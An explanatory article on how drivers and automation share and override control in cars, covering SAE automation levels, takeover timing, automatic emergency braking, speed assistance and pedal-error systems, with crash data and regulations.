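# Shared control between driver and machine in cars: machines that check the driver, and drivers who must take over from the machine

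## How a driver and a machine can divide control of a car

Many cars on sale can do part of the driving themselves. Cameras and radar sense the road, software works out what is on it, and motors and valves act on the steering, the brakes and the engine. The same equipment can check a person who is driving and correct a dangerous command, or it can drive while a person stands by to correct its mistakes. Manufacturers often put both functions into one car. Either way, safety depends on one party catching the other's mistakes, and people and machines are not equally good at that.

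Suppose a person is driving on a motorway at 120 km/h towards a stationary car in the same lane. The machine measures the gap and the closing speed, and does nothing as long as the driver brakes in time. If the driver is looking at a phone or presses the accelerator by mistake, the machine brakes or cuts the power. A machine in this role is a verifier, which checks the driver's command against a safety criterion before or while the command takes effect.

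The roles can also be reversed, so that the machine holds the lane and the speed while the person behind the wheel is the backup. On the same road and at the same distances, if the software fails to recognise the stopped car, or recognises it but cannot handle it, the person has to notice the failure and brake or steer.

### Sharing and trading

The standard terms come from undersea robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) distinguished shared control, in which an operator and a computer act on the same task at the same time, from traded control, in which they take turns having full control.

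Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives examples of how driver and machine share control of a car. Power steering extends what the driver's arms can do, and a lane-keeping system that adds its own turning force reduces the driver's effort. Inagaki also counts "partitioning", where the driver steers and the computer controls the speed. According to Marcano, Díaz and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles*, most researchers do not count partitioning as shared control. Marcano and colleagues favour a stricter definition, under which driver and machine must both act continuously on one specific task, both must perceive as well as act, and each must be able to do the task alone under ideal circumstances. This definition excludes lane-departure warnings and antilock brakes.

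A simple formula, which Marcano and colleagues use for steering, covers sharing and trading together:

$$u = \lambda u_a + (1-\lambda)\,u_d, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Here $u_d$ is the driver's input, $u_a$ is the machine's, $u$ is what the car receives, and $\lambda$ is the machine's authority. If the driver asks for 10 degrees of steering, the machine asks for 2, and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the car gets 8. Traded control is the special case in which $\lambda$ is only ever 0 or 1. (Readers who go on to the literature should check which way round the weight runs: Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, attach $\lambda$ to the driver's share.)

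The formula is literally true only of steer-by-wire cars, where no shaft joins the steering wheel to the road wheels and a computer can blend the driver's and the machine's commands. Marcano and colleagues point out that the machine can have final control over the steering in these cars. In an ordinary car, the driver and the motor push on the same steering column, so each is subject to the other's force, and a driver who pushes hard enough overpowers the motor.

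A verifier fits neither label perfectly. While the driver brakes well, the machine contributes nothing. If the driver brakes too weakly and the machine adds pressure, the two share the braking. If the driver does not brake at all, the machine controls the brakes for a second or two and then returns control to the driver, which looks more like a very short trade.

### The automation levels

The usual classification of cars that drive themselves part of the time has six levels and comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineering association that writes vehicle industry standards. At Level 0, the person does all the sustained driving. At Level 1, the machine handles either steering or speed. At Level 2, partial automation, it handles both, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to step in at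 any moment. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions and the driver may look away, but must resume control when the car signals. Level 4 cars need no human backup within their set conditions, and Level 5 cars need none anywhere a typical driver could drive.

The line between Levels 2 and 3 matters most here. SAE International (2021) draws it by separating monitoring from "receptivity", which it illustrates with a fire alarm that a person can notice without having monitored it. A Level 3 driver need only be receptive, while a Level 2 driver must monitor without waiting for an alarm. Marketing departments have tried to blur the line with names like "Level 2-Plus". One of the drafters of the SAE document objected that "There are no in-betweens!" in an interview with SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021).

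A level records the manufacturer's design intention, which no test can measure. It specifies the role the manufacturer gave the person, but doesn't show whether the person can fill it. Under SAE International's definitions, a Level 3 driver who has improperly fallen asleep is still the "fallback-ready user", the term for the person who must be able to take over. Gerber, Schroeter and Ho (2023), in *A human factors perspective on how to keep SAE Level 3 conditional automated driving safe*, object that the terminology leaves out the human factors of this safety-critical transition from machine to driver. *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in the European project FAME's glossary of automated driving, still gives the 2021 definition as the current consensus.

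The scale's other limit is that it leaves out verifiers. SAE International excludes automatic emergency braking because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's role, so a car with an excellent verifier and no other automation is Level 0.

### Who can overrule whom

The driver and the machine can each override the other. In a driver override, the driver's input cancels or takes priority over what the machine is doing. In a machine intervention, the machine changes, blocks or adds to the driver's commands.

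People in aviation have long held that the human should always keep final authority. Inagaki doubts that anyone can settle the matter by principle, and the chapter gives cases on both sides. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, heard a terrain warning and at once tried to climb, but forgot that they had earlier extended the speed brakes, and the aircraft crashed. A mechanism that retracted the brakes when the pilots applied full thrust could have saved it, and it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and extended speed brakes at once. But the collision-avoidance system in airliners sometimes issues needless instructions to climb or descend, and pilots may disregard them when they are sure they are wrong. The Cali case favours intervention because the pilots clearly intended to climb, whereas a driver's intention is often less clear.

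The ten-step scale of automation that Inagaki reproduces from Sheridan's work also includes intermediate levels. At one level the computer acts only if the human approves, and at another it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. On a motorway, such a veto may be worth very little because the time runs out before the driver has understood the proposal.

SAE International specifies that Level 2 and Level 3 systems disengage immediately when the driver requests it. At Level 3, this is because the driver must be able to deal with faults that the automation may not be monitoring, such as a broken suspension part, and cannot do so while the system keeps control. A Level 4 car does not need its occupant to deal with such faults, and it may delay handing over control, for example in the middle of a tight curve.

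The designs below differ in whether the driver or the machine acts by default, what happens if the other does nothing, and which can overrule the other.

| | Driver with a verifier | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts by default? | The driver | The machine steers and controls speed; the driver watches the road | The machine, which also watches the road |
| Who can overrule whom? | The machine can intervene; whether the driver can cancel that depends on the design | The driver can override at once | The driver can override at once; the machine can ask the driver to take over |
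| What if the other party does nothing? | The driver's command stands | The machine's mistake stands; some cars stop if the driver seems not to be supervising | The machine drives on for some seconds, then disengages; some cars then stop by themselves |

The bottom row matters most. When a verifier fails to act, the driver is no worse off than in an ordinary car, unless the driver has come to rely on the verifier, but when a Level 2 driver fails to act, nobody corrects the machine's error.

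Level 3 is harder to define precisely. The car tells the driver to resume control by issuing a takeover request, which SAE International calls a "request to intervene". According to SAE, the car can then drive on for "at least several seconds", and it disengages "an appropriate time" after the request. It may then carry out what the field calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, usually stopping, but the definition does not require one. Working from the 2016 edition of the standard, Inagaki (2018) explained the consequence in *レベル 3 の自動運転* ("Level 3 automated driving"). A driver might miss the request, or notice it and still be wondering what to do when the time is up. If the system then switches off on schedule, neither the machine nor the driver controls the car. Inagaki and Sheridan (2019), in *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*, treated this as a design problem and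 proposed a method for deriving the best form of request.

### Why watching makes a person worse at stepping in

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that standing by to take over a task is harder than doing it. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about operators in process plants. Designers there automated whatever they could and left the operator with the rest, chiefly watching the automation and taking over when it failed.

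An operator's judgement of when and how much to adjust a process fades without practice, so a former expert who has spent months watching may take over as a beginner. Experienced operators change a process with a few well-judged actions, while beginners overshoot and set it swinging around the target. When the process responds oddly, an operator who is out of practice cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last action was clumsy. Knowledge fades too, since recall depends on frequent use. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

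Someone in control maintains awareness of the situation, a running mental picture of the process that includes predictions and decisions as well as readings. This picture takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Watching does not reliably keep the picture up to date. Bainbridge cites laboratory work on vigilance from around 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

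Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this part of the argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's rules, and then made the program fail. Low situation awareness (roughly, a grasp of what is going on and what will happen next) was associated with slower decisions after the failure. They thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, because people retain information better when they work it out themselves than when they watch a program do it. How much awareness the operators lost depended heavily on how much control they kept.

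An operator usually has to take over because something has already gone wrong and unusual actions are needed. Bainbridge concludes that the operator therefore needs to be more skilled than average and less heavily loaded. But automation has left the operator less practised, and the emergency adds to the load, so only someone already in control could do the task well.

The loss of practice probably matters less in cars, at least for now, because most people with a Level 2 car still drive by hand on other roads, and braking for an obstacle is an ordinary skill. The loss of awareness matters more, because a plant operator might have minutes to catch up, while a driver closing on a stopped car has seconds. Bainbridge advised that when a failure unfolds within a few seconds and without earlier signs, the response must be automatic, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure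 are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. By that standard, relying on the driver as a backup is a poor way to avoid hitting a stopped car.

Bainbridge also warned that automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, and wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A driving system that overlooks a stopped car instead fails silently. It holds its speed and gives no warning on the dashboard, so an inattentive driver has no cue except the road.

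One remedy is to give the person more to do. Researchers have long discussed intermediate degrees of automation as a way to keep operators involved, for example in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). But a driver can keep a hand on the wheel without paying attention to the road, and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the few systematic studies of intermediate automation as having "somewhat mixed results". Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which computer help made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

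This argument does not apply to a software verifier, which does not get bored and monitors as well in the third hour as in the first minute. Its weaknesses are gaps in what its sensors detect and wrong assumptions about what the driver wants.

### The handover timeline

The passing of control from the machine to the driver is the handover. With a takeover request, it runs roughly like this:

1. The car issues the request.
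2. The driver's eyes return to the road.
3. The hands return to the wheel and a foot to the pedals.
4. The driver makes a first deliberate input, by steering or braking.
5. The driver has the car under stable control.

The order can vary, since some drivers grab the wheel before looking up. Takeover time, the measure experiments most often report, is the interval from step 1 to step 4. The time budget also starts at step 1, but it ends when the automation reaches its limit or the car hits something. In a silent failure there is no step 1, so both intervals start at the critical event, and the driver has to discover the problem before taking any of the other steps.

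A takeover time shorter than the time budget can still be too long to prevent a crash. At 120 km/h a car covers about 33 metres a second. If the takeover request comes 200 metres before a stopped car and the speed stays constant, the time budget is 6 seconds. But the car needs about 69 metres to stop under hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, so the driver must be braking fully within 3.9 seconds. At half that braking rate, the limit is 1.8 seconds. A car that slows down as soon as it issues the request gives the driver more time.

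Takeover time also does not show how well the driver took over. A driver who wrenches the wheel after one second, without checking the next lane, has a very short takeover time but may still be far from reaching step 5.

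## Automatic emergency braking and speed assistance

Automatic emergency braking already checks the driver in most new cars. A 2024 rule from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, defines it as a system that brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not braked, or adds force if the driver is already braking. Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to fit it to nearly all their American vehicles, and the last of them met the target in 2026, according to ClubAlfa's *Stellantis crosses the finish line as heavy-duty trucks finally get standard AEB*. The standard was low, since a system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph (16 km/h) in a test at 12 or 25 mph. Regulators now want cars to stop from much higher speeds, where it is harder to decide when the machine should act.

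### From detection to full braking

A forward-facing camera, often paired with a radar, detects objects ahead. Radar measures distance and closing speed directly, while a camera is better for working out what an object is. Software tracks each object from moment to moment and predicts whether it will be in the car's path. If so, the software computes the time to collision, which is the gap $d$ divided by the closing speed $v_{rel}$:

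$$TTC = \frac{d}{v_{rel}}$$

A car doing 100 km/h (27.8 metres a second), 60 metres from a stationary one, has a time to collision of 2.2 seconds.

As this number falls, the system typically warns the driver, then brakes partially, then brakes fully. Mercedes-Benz's 2009 system warned the driver about 2.6 seconds before the predicted impact, braked at roughly 40% of full force from 1.6 seconds, and braked fully from 0.6 seconds. Partial braking slows the car somewhat and warns the driver with a jolt that few miss. It also does less harm than full braking if the system has made a mistake.

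### Why it waits

The system waits until 0.6 seconds before a predicted collision to brake fully because a driver can often still steer around an obstacle after it has become too late to stop.

A car travelling at speed $v$ and slowing at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. Dividing by $v$ gives the last moment, counted back from the impact, at which braking can still prevent the collision with a stationary obstacle:

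$$t_{brake} = \frac{v}{2a}$$

To swerve, the car has to move sideways by some distance $y$. With constant sideways acceleration $a_y$ it covers $\tfrac{1}{2}a_y t^2$ in time $t$, so the last moment to swerve is:

$$t_{swerve} = \sqrt{\frac{2y}{a_y}}$$

At 100 km/h, with hard braking at 8 m/s², the driver must brake at least 1.7 seconds before impact. A swerve of 1.8 metres, about the width of a car, at 6 m/s² takes only 0.8 seconds. In the 0.9 seconds between, the driver can no longer stop but can still get past. (Real brakes and tyres need a few tenths of a second to respond, so the true limits come somewhat earlier.)

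Some drivers in that interval have not seen the obstacle, and others are about to overtake it. If the machine brakes hard, it may disrupt a manoeuvre that the driver has under control, perhaps with another car close behind. If it waits until 0.8 seconds and the driver does nothing, the car still hits the obstacle at about 74 km/h, even with full braking.

The braking limit depends on speed but the swerving limit does not, and with these values the two are equal at about 45 km/h. Below that speed, a system can wait until it is too late for the driver to swerve and still prevent the crash by braking. At higher speeds, the designer must either let the system brake while the driver could still swerve or accept some collisions at reduced speed. Slippery roads make this choice worse because they widen the gap between the limits. With half the grip, the braking limit at 100 km/h doubles to 3.5 seconds,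 but the swerving limit rises only to 1.1 seconds.

The driver's actions can help show whether early automatic braking is appropriate. Someone who is already braking, but too weakly, has evidently decided to slow down, so the machine can add force early with little risk of working against the driver. Using an indicator or turning the wheel suggests that the driver intends to steer away instead, and early braking may then interfere.

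### False alarms

Waiting also lets some apparent hazards clear before the system acts. The car ahead may finish its turn and leave the lane, or the road may bend past a parked van that had seemed to be in the way. *Advanced Driver Assistance System (ADAS) Performance Variability with Partial Overlap Targets* describes a stationary vehicle at the side of the road as particularly difficult, because a system struggles to distinguish it reliably from harmless roadside structures without nuisance activations.

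Even a very accurate system will brake fairly often when it shouldn't, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets 10,000 scenes a year that look at all like a coming collision, including one real emergency every ten years. A hundred such cars would then meet a million of these scenes a year, including ten real emergencies. The table shows three hypothetical ways of tuning the software.

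| Tuning | Emergencies in which it brakes | Harmless scenes in which it brakes | Correct brakings | Wrong brakings | Share of brakings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Middle | 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| Eager | 99.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 91% |

With the middle tuning, the software judges 99.999% of harmless scenes correctly, but half of its braking events are still mistakes. A million cars brake by mistake 100,000 times a year, although each driver experiences this only once in ten years, which seems tolerable.

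A designer could reasonably accept more false activations than correct ones, because most false activations only frighten people, while a missed emergency can kill. But some false activations cause rear-end crashes, and a driver who has experienced three false activations and no correct one has a reason to switch the system off.

Complaints of false braking have led to investigations and recalls. Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars in October 2021 after a software update caused false collision warnings and braking. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of braking with nothing in the way. Drivers of heavy trucks have reported the same problem. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* reports that NHTSA's investigation of certain Freightliner trucks, opened in May 2023 after 18 complaints, is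 still active. Some of those trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. Truckers have also told regulators that the shadow of an overpass or guardrails on a curve triggered the brakes. The rate of false braking can't be calculated from complaints, because most drivers never report it and nobody counts the harmless situations in which the system correctly didn't brake.

### How many crashes it prevents

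The largest study is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. Nine carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles of model years 2015 to 2023, and analysts matched the records to police reports from 16 states.

Police reports do not record how far each car had travelled, so the study needed another measure of exposure to traffic. It used crashes in which the car was itself hit from behind, which its own emergency braking should not affect. If $S$ is the number of crashes in which cars struck the vehicle ahead, $C$ is the number in which they were struck from behind, and the subscripts stand for equipped and unequipped cars, the effectiveness is:

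$$E = 1 - \frac{S_e/C_e}{S_u/C_u}$$

If unequipped cars strike 100 vehicles for every 100 times they are struck, and equipped cars strike 51, the effectiveness is 49%. PARTS found almost exactly this figure after adjusting for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the type of road (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 49.7%).

False braking could bias this method. If equipped cars brake needlessly and other cars run into them, $C_e$ rises and the system looks better than it is. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* reports that an analysis based on recorded mileage gave a reduction of 50%, against 48% from the crash-based method, which suggests that this effect is small.

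Carmakers help govern PARTS, so it matters that researchers outside the industry get similar figures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared more than 160,000 rear-end crashes by the kind of vehicle struck. Its *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) reports the results. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the cars were 2016 to 2020 models with and without the equipment, in 18 states.

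| Type of crash | Reduction with emergency braking | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any front-to-rear crash | 49% | PARTS |
| Front-to-rear, moderate or worse injury | 55% | PARTS |
| Front-to-rear, serious or fatal injury | 42% | PARTS |
| Rear-end crash into another passenger vehicle | 53% | IIHS |
| Rear-end crash into a motorcycle | 41% | IIHS |
| Rear-end crash into a medium or heavy truck | 38% | IIHS |
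| Crash with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar, with injury | 8.5% | PARTS |

PARTS estimated that emergency braking reduced all front-to-rear crashes by 45.5% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 51.6% in those from 2021 to 2023. A study of General Motors cars from 2020 to 2024, covered in CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026), linked emergency braking to 57% fewer injury crashes, though General Motors was a partner in that research. The European evidence is older. In 2015, Fildes and colleagues pooled crash data from Europe and Australia and found 38% fewer rear-end crashes among cars with early, low-speed systems.

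All these figures are for cars fitted with the equipment, even if the driver had switched it off. They also combine crashes that were prevented with crashes that braking made less severe. The less severe crashes probably explain part of the 55% for injuries, since a car that hits at 20 km/h instead of 50 may injure nobody but still appear in a police report.

The IIHS has found no such benefit from Level 2 features. In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, Jessica Jermakian, its vice president of vehicle research, says of adaptive cruise control and lane centring, "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology". The same cameras and brakes seem to do more good when they check the driver than when the driver has to supervise them, although the two kinds of system also address different crashes.

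### Speed, darkness and awkward obstacles

The smaller reduction in serious and fatal crashes is consistent with stopping distance increasing with speed. PARTS suggests that many of these crashes involve high speeds or impaired drivers, beyond what the systems can handle. Matt Moore of the Highway Loss Data Institute, the IIHS's sister organisation, says in a press release from Mazda (2026) that crash avoidance systems mainly eliminate lower-speed crashes.

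PARTS also found emergency braking less effective in the dark, on curves, in bad weather and on roads that were not dry. A follow-up, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), found that equipped cars were the striking car in rear-end crashes more often than expected on ice and snow, on curves and with older drivers. It tentatively attributes the ice and snow result to poor traction or limited sensors, but equipped cars may simply be more common in some regions than in others. It also cites earlier PARTS work in which effectiveness fell from 52% for drivers under 25 to 35% for those 75 and over. The reason for this drop has not been established, but the report suggests that other cars may change lanes in front of older drivers more often, which leaves the system less time.

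Track tests show weaknesses more directly. The IIHS introduced a harder test in 2024, with runs at 31, 37 and 43 mph (50 to 69 km/h). IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reports that 22 of 30 vehicles earned one of the top two ratings. Earlier, only three of the first ten small SUVs had passed. But the poorly rated vehicles hit a motorcycle target even at the lowest speed, according to ConsumerAffairs' *These 22 vehicles are best at avoiding collisions*. In a later round of tests, cargo vans and heavy pickups did worse than cars, according to Jalopnik's *IIHS Launches New Attack In War To Make Heavy-Duty Trucks*.

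Crossing traffic is even harder for emergency braking to handle. In November 2026 the American motoring organisation AAA tested four 2026 models whose emergency braking also covers junctions. All four avoided every collision in a standard left-turn test, but three failed when another vehicle turned into their path, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Finds Intersection AEB Handles Left Turns, but Three of Four Vehicles* (2026). One of the four, the Hyundai Tucson, did not respond in left turns made without the indicator. A system that relies on the indicator to detect a turn will not protect drivers who forget to signal.

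Emergency braking also does not reliably protect a driver who has stopped watching the road while using a Level 2 system. It did not prevent the fatal Ford crashes of 2024, in which cars hit stationary vehicles on motorways at night.

### What the rules require, and who can override

UN Regulation 152, which the EU applies to cars and vans, requires that the driver be able to interrupt both the warning and the braking. The driver can do this with any positive action that indicates awareness of the emergency, such as kick-down (pressing the accelerator to the floor) or operating the indicator. However, a driver who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake also presses it to the floor, so kick-down can interrupt braking that the driver wants.

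The regulation requires a passenger car to avoid hitting a stationary car from speeds up to about 40 km/h, just under the speed at which the last moment to brake and the last moment to swerve coincide. From 60 km/h, it may still hit the stationary car at up to 35 km/h. Braking at 8 m/s² from the last moment to swerve would reduce the impact speed to about 30 km/h. On these assumptions, a carmaker can comply with a system that holds off hard braking until the driver can no longer steer clear.

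The American standard, FMVSS 127, requires much more. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. It must also brake when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians, though it need not avoid every collision at those speeds. In the tests with a stationary target, the car must stop unaided from up to 80 km/h. At the highest speeds the test driver also brakes, but not hard enough. From 80 km/h, braking must begin 1.4 seconds before impact, about 0.6 seconds before the last chance to swerve. A car that meets the standard will therefore sometimes brake hard while an attentive driver still intends to steer round the obstacle.

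FMVSS 127 also bars carmakers from fitting a switch whose only purpose is to turn off emergency braking, except in police vehicles. Its tests barely cover overriding the system with the accelerator, because the test driver releases the pedal after the warning. They include two checks for false braking, in which the car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars. These checks may expose a crude fault, but they cannot show whether a system brakes wrongly once in 10,000 situations or once in a million.

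The main carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and the court has put the case on hold. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports that the association calls compliance practically impossible with available technology and predicts that cars will brake unpredictably. The formulas support part of this complaint, because a system must intervene earlier to stop a car from a higher speed, when more situations are still ambiguous. They don't show how often a well-made system would brake wrongly. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year.

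The standard is due to bind the major carmakers from September 2029. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the date to September 2031, which would require a final rule. Its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asks for data on false braking. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

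### Speed assistance

Emergency braking mostly corrects something the driver did not intend, while intelligent speed assistance checks a choice that is often deliberate. Speed assistance gets the speed limit from a camera that reads road signs, a digital map, or both, and compares it with the car's speed. If the car is over the limit, the system may warn the driver with a sound or vibration, push back through the accelerator pedal, or reduce engine power.

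The EU has required speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024, under Regulation 2019/2144. The system must let the driver exceed the speed it prompts. In versions that act on the accelerator or the engine, the driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator pedal harder. The driver can also switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

Letting the driver override speed assistance makes sense for three reasons. The machine may have the limit wrong, for instance because the camera has read a sign meant for an exit lane, or because roadworks have changed the limit and the map is out of date. The driver may also have a reason for speeding that the machine cannot detect. And a speeding driver usually has time to notice a warning and decide what to do, unlike one who is 1.7 seconds from a stopped car.

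Because drivers can override it, the system does least for people who speed on purpose. Lai and Carsten reported in 2012 on a British field trial in which 79 drivers used cars that kept to the speed limit unless the driver overrode the system. Excessive speeding fell, but drivers tended to override the system on the roads where they perhaps needed it most, and those who stood to gain most in safety were more likely to do so. There are few published figures on how often drivers switch off the systems in today's European cars. Because these systems reset at every start, measuring this would mean logging individual trips.

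The United States has no such requirement, and speed assistance there mostly gives drivers information. Motor1 reports that two-thirds of the 2025 models the IIHS has tested show the driver the speed limit, and Jermakian thinks that even this can help people choose a safe speed. NHTSA proposes to finish its research on speed assistance by 2031 and include the technology in its safety ratings in 2035, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests*.

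## Pressing the wrong pedal: when a machine should refuse a driver's command

The override rules for emergency braking and speed assistance treat a hard press of the accelerator as deliberate, but the driver may have meant to brake.

### The Katy crash

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and hit a house, killing a woman inside. The driver, who was alone in the car, had minor injuries. The main source is the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report by the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 system, but overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The street has a speed limit of 30 mph (48 km/h) and ends at a junction where all traffic must turn right. The car went straight on and was travelling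 at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) when it crashed. It was daylight, and the road was dry.

Tesla had given a similar account a few days after the crash. Ashok Elluswamy, a Tesla executive, wrote that the car reached 73 mph and that the driver "had the accelerator pressed even after the crash", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The NTSB's preliminary findings support the speed and indicate that the accelerator was fully pressed, but so far only Tesla has said that the pedal stayed down after the impact. If it did, that would be consistent with the driver mistaking it for the brake, but also with the driver having lost consciousness.

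Nobody has yet established why the driver pressed the pedal. AP took the finding to suggest that the self-driving software was not to blame. That may be right, but the NTSB is still investigating all aspects of the crash and has not determined a cause. The data show that the driver overrode the software, but not whether something the car did beforehand prompted the press. The driver had told police that the self-driving software was on, which is consistent with the NTSB's account that the driver engaged the system and then overrode it.

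The legal questions were also open when the preliminary report came out. Police arrested the driver for manslaughter on 1 July, and by mid-July the driver had not entered a plea, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). Police reported that the driver was not drunk. The victim's family has sued Tesla. The NTSB will give the probable cause in its final report, and NHTSA is investigating the crash separately.

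Whatever the cause, the car's computer probably had some time to act. If the car was at the speed limit when the pedal went down and it then accelerated at 5 m/s², it needed 3.6 seconds and 80 metres to reach 70 mph. The actual figures may differ, because the NTSB has not yet published how long the pedal stayed down.

### How a car can recognise the wrong pedal

In a modern car, the accelerator is an electrical sensor. A computer reads the pedal's position, works out how much torque (turning force) the driver is asking for, and commands the engine or motor accordingly. Pedal-error control adds a check before that command goes out. If the signals suggest a mistake, the computer limits the torque:

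$$T = \min(T_{driver},\ T_{cap})$$

Here $T_{driver}$ is the torque the driver requests and $T_{cap}$ is the limit. When the limit is zero, the car gets no power, and some systems also apply the brakes.

The signals that a driver has pressed the wrong pedal include how far and how fast the pedal was pressed, the car's speed, and whether an obstacle is in the way. In a 2020 certification scheme, Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) separated devices that detect obstacles from those that do not (*急発進等抑制装置に係る先行個別認定の追加募集について*, 2020). A device that cannot detect obstacles must rely mostly on how the driver presses the pedal, and a driver pulling out quickly into a gap in traffic may press it much as a mistaken driver does.

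In *Identifying Pedal Misapplication Behavior using Event Data Recorders*, Smith, Sherony and colleagues searched American crash records from 1997 to 2015 for cars whose recorders had stored the last seconds before the crash. They looked for hard, fast presses of the accelerator in types of crash where earlier work had found pedal errors. After weighting, between 4% and 5% of the crashes showed signs of a pedal error, compared with an earlier estimate of 0.2%. More than a quarter of these drivers pressed the accelerator to 99% or more, and more than an eighth pressed both pedals at once.

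A system that reacted only to a floored accelerator would therefore miss most of these errors. Tesla has told NHTSA that in its cars the brake overrides the accelerator when the driver presses both, but this protects only the minority of drivers who also press the brake.

The researchers selected only hard presses, so these figures cannot show how many mistaken presses are gentle. They also assumed that hard presses from a standstill or at a junction were deliberate, so they left out many errors of the kind that happen in car parks.

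A warning alone may not help much, because more than half the drivers were less than two seconds from a collision when they pressed the wrong pedal. A driver who believes their foot is on the brake may also press harder when the car surges.

In Japan, older people are eight times more likely than other drivers to press the wrong pedal, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for 'pedal error'*. But drivers of all kinds make the mistake, and TRL, a British transport research organisation, lists risk factors other than age, such as short stature, hesitant braking and a poorly placed foot. TRL also notes that the error occurs throughout driving, as well as when people park or set off.

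### What UN Regulation 175 requires

The international standard for these systems, UN Regulation 175 on "Acceleration Control for Pedal Error", focuses on cars that are setting off. It came into force on 23 June 2025. The UN treaty record lists 59 parties, including the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States. The regulation sets out how a system can gain approval, and each country decides whether to require carmakers to fit one. It covers only cars without a clutch pedal. In British crash data, seven out of eight pedal errors involved automatics.

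MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準の概要*, an outline of the standard, describes the test. The car stands still with an obstacle 1.0 or 1.5 metres away, and the driver moves from the brake to the accelerator and presses it to the floor. The car passes if it does not touch the obstacle. It also passes if it hits the obstacle at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% more slowly than it would have been going with no obstacle there.

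A car that accelerates steadily at $a$ from a standstill reaches speed $v = \sqrt{2ad}$ after a distance $d$. At 4 m/s², an unchecked car would hit the obstacle at 10.2 km/h from 1.0 metre away and at 12.5 km/h from 1.5 metres. To pass, the car must hit it at no more than 7.1 km/h from 1.0 metre, where the 30% rule is the stricter one, and 8 km/h from 1.5 metres. Impact energy rises with the square of the speed, so meeting either limit cuts the energy by at least half. That is useful protection against driving through a shop window, but a car can pass without stopping before the obstacle.

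The driver must get a visual warning when the system intervenes. Carmakers may let drivers switch the system off, but the car must then show that the system is off.

An amendment extends the standard to creeping cars (automatics that roll slowly when the driver releases the brake) and adds pedestrians to the obstacles. MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要* (2026) describes a looser requirement for creeping cars, which must either avoid the obstacle or limit acceleration by the moment of impact, with no maximum impact speed.

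Japan, which proposed the standard, will require the original version on new domestic models from 1 September 2028 and on new imported models a year later. The amended version, which in Japan also covers trucks of up to 3.5 tonnes, applies to new models from September 2030 and to models already in production from September 2032. South Korea plans a requirement at the same technical level from 2029, according to The Asia Business Daily.

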